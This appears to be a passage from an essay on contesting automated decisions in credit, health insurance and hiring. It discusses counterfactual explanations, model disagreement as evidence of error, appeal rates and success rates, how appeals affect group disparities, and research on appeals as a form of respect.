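The company's choice of explanation also matters, because many different changes could reverse a refusal. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that she needed a ratio below a certain figure, she can calculate that hers was already low enough. If it tells her that a larger deposit would have helped, she has no reason to suspect a mistake. As a much simpler solution than an explanation, they propose that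 the bank show applicants the data it holds and ask whether the data are correct.

Discrimination is harder to detect when it depends on a combination of traits. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to test every combination of protected traits. Even if each trait has only one alternative value, there are seven combinations for three traits and 1,023 for ten. A company that selects its own explanations could leave out the one that would reveal discrimination.

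Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance that achieves nothing in practice. He proposes that lenders justify a refusal much as a court justifies a judgment, by setting out the facts, the rules and the reasoning that connects them. A borrower could dispute any of these, whereas most people can't act on a list of numerical weights. His evidence is mainly legal analysis and studies in which lawyers struggled with technical explanations, so it doesn't show how ordinary borrowers would respond to either kind of explanation.

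These criticisms apply more strongly to lenders that send applicants the output of a standard tool and consider the duty fulfilled than to explanation itself. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether an explanation justifies overturning a decision, but Huang and Grote ask only whether it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review. A counterfactual showing that an applicant would have been approved if she were white could be enough to start one. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside and focus on whether a decision meets the lender's own standards.

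### Evidence that can overturn a decision

By those standards, Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should change a result. One is wrong data, such as the stranger's debt. They recommend letting applicants see their data and run corrected figures through the model to find out whether the error affected the decision.

Another is a relevant fact that was not among the model's inputs. A borrower might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. Refusing the loan could be reasonable given the original data but wrong given the contract. Human reviewers have the clearest advantage in such cases, as with the loan officers in Zhejiang who asked borrowers about their circumstances.

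The least familiar kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that a computer starts from, so a lender could easily have ended up with a different model that performed just as well overall. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 60 would refuse an applicant while 40 would approve her. If refusal is the right answer, 40 models are wrong, and if approval is right, 60 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her:

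chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

A decision is "wrong" here if it differs from the one the lender would make if it knew the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the facts on file. The formula assumes that those facts are correct and that the lender has no reason to prefer the model it chose. Agreement among models proves much less than disagreement, because 100 models trained on the same biased records could all make the same mistake.

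Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. This reading goes well beyond the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which doesn't mention a duty to train extra models. Letting people query a model is also risky, since enough queries could reveal how it works or expose other people's data. Huang and Grote accept that companies would have to limit the number of queries, and suggest that case workers could help people use them well. Without that help, a tool for testing the model would mostly benefit applicants who already understand credit scoring.

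### How often people appeal and win

The best figures come from US health insurance, because insurers have to report appeals to the federal government. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has analysed these reports for two kinds of private insurance: Marketplace plans, which people buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov, and Medicare Advantage plans, which mainly cover people aged 65 and over.

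| Decisions in 2023 | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, claims for care | Under 1% | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage, requests to approve care in advance | 11.7% | 81.7% |

The Medicare Advantage figure includes partial successes. Overall, appeals overturned about 10% of those plans' denials, but fewer than 1 in 200 of the marketplace plans' denials. People may be more willing to appeal when they are waiting for treatment than when they have a bill to dispute, and their doctors may help. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal its batch denials, which is between the two rates.

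These figures show that people can leave most denials unchallenged even when a large majority of appeals succeed. They cover insurers' denials whether or not a model played a part, so they can't show whether appeals work better against decisions made by people or by software.

Comparable data for other automated commercial decisions is scarce. US mortgage lenders report whether they approved each application, but not whether a refused applicant asked them to reconsider. The figures in the Uber case show how many drivers' accounts the company deactivated, but not how many drivers appealed or returned to work. Colorado's new rights in hiring could eventually produce such data, if employers have to disclose it.

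Appeals do little to reduce a disparity when few people appeal. In the earlier worked example, the lender's model rejects 580 of the 1,000 applicants in group B. If 2% of those rejected appeal and half succeed, about 12 appeals produce six more approvals. Approvals in group B rise from 420 to 426, and the selection-rate ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.71 if nobody in group A appeals.

Most of the wrongful rejections remain after appeal. Of the 580 people rejected, 210 would have repaid. Even if all six successful appeals come from those 210, the other 204 still have no loan, and group B's wrongful rejection rate falls only from 35% to 34%.

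Appeals can also widen the gap. If 6% of the 400 rejected applicants in group A appeal and half succeed, group A gains 12 loans and group B gains 6. The difference between the groups grows from 180 loans to 186, even though officers treat every appeal the same way.

### What a high success rate can't measure

The success rate of appeals can overstate the share of refusals that are wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Some appeal because they have strong evidence, which pushes the success rate above the error rate among other applicants. In the example, applying the 50% success rate to all refusals in group B would give 290 wrongful refusals, when the true figure is 210.

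The success rate of appeals could also understate the overall error rate. If the model's most common mistake is one that applicants can't see, such as a misleading proxy, the people it affects may not know to appeal. Even if officers decide every appeal correctly, the lender learns only that six refusals were wrong and six were right, and nothing about the other 568. Judging from the appeals alone, the lender can't rule out an overall error rate anywhere from 1% to 99%.

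A successful appeal does not always mean the model made a mistake. The applicant may have supplied a new document, or the officer may have been lenient. A low success rate is also ambiguous, because the model may be accurate or the officers may only be confirming its recommendations. To measure the errors that nobody contests, a lender would have to give its appeals officers a random sample of refusals from people who did not appeal.

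There is little direct evidence on which groups challenge automated decisions about loans or jobs, but there are good reasons to expect differences. Appealing makes financial sense if:

chance of winning × value of winning > cost of appealing

Suppose a loan is worth £300 more to an applicant than the next best option. If an appeal takes £40 worth of time, it is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above about 13%. For someone who would lose a day's pay of £120 to collect the documents, the chance has to be above 40%. The same procedure is therefore less useful to people with less flexible jobs, and probably to those who don't read the lender's language well. The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case was unusual in pursuing a dispute over a €10 monthly contract as far as the EU's highest court.

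A lender could reduce this inequality by correcting errors without waiting for each applicant to complain. If it finds that a data error caused one applicant's refusal, it can search its records for the same error and reopen the other cases. One appeal would then help many people, including those who would never have appealed.

### Appeals as respect

Another argument for appeals, besides correcting errors, is that they treat people as entitled to a say in how a company judges them. This matters because a refusal can change someone's plans. On this view, an applicant deserves a hearing even if the original decision was right.

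The September 2026 experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also tested the theory that job seekers value appeals only for correcting errors. As with the opt-out, the results count against the theory. When wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, an appeal's effect on people's choices changed by less than three percentage points. The researchers had decided in advance that a change of less than five points would be too small to matter. The effect of the independent bias audit also changed by less than five points.

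Having a human make the final decision had a less clear effect. It raised a system's appeal by about 29 points at error rates of 10% and 20%, but by 24 points at 30%. This decline is, if anything, the opposite of what the error-correction theory predicts, though it was not significant under an alternative statistical method.

None of this establishes that respect is the reason people value appeals. The descriptions never mentioned how often appeals succeeded. Respondents may have assumed that a company with a poor model would also handle appeals poorly, which would cancel out the greater need for appeals. Appealing, like opting out, had no drawback in the experiment.

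Older research fits the respect theory more directly. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite experiments by Lind and co-authors in which people judged a procedure fairer when they could express their views, even if it was too late to change the decision. In earlier work by Folger, having a say reduced people's sense of injustice without improving their outcome.

A more accurate model does not replace the right to appeal. Suppose a company cuts wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% and abolishes appeals at the same time. More qualified people would get through, but those still rejected would lose a right they valued. The company might not notice, because people don't always avoid employers whose methods they distrust. On a five-point scale, respondents rated their willingness to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24, but the legitimacy of the practice at 2.85.

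The same research gives companies a reason to offer appeals that do very little. If being heard makes people feel fairly treated whatever the outcome, a lender could reduce complaints with a polite officer who never changes a decision. An applicant can't tell from one conversation whether the officer seriously considered her case. She would need to know how many appeals succeed and what reviewers record about them, and none of the review rights described here gives her that information.
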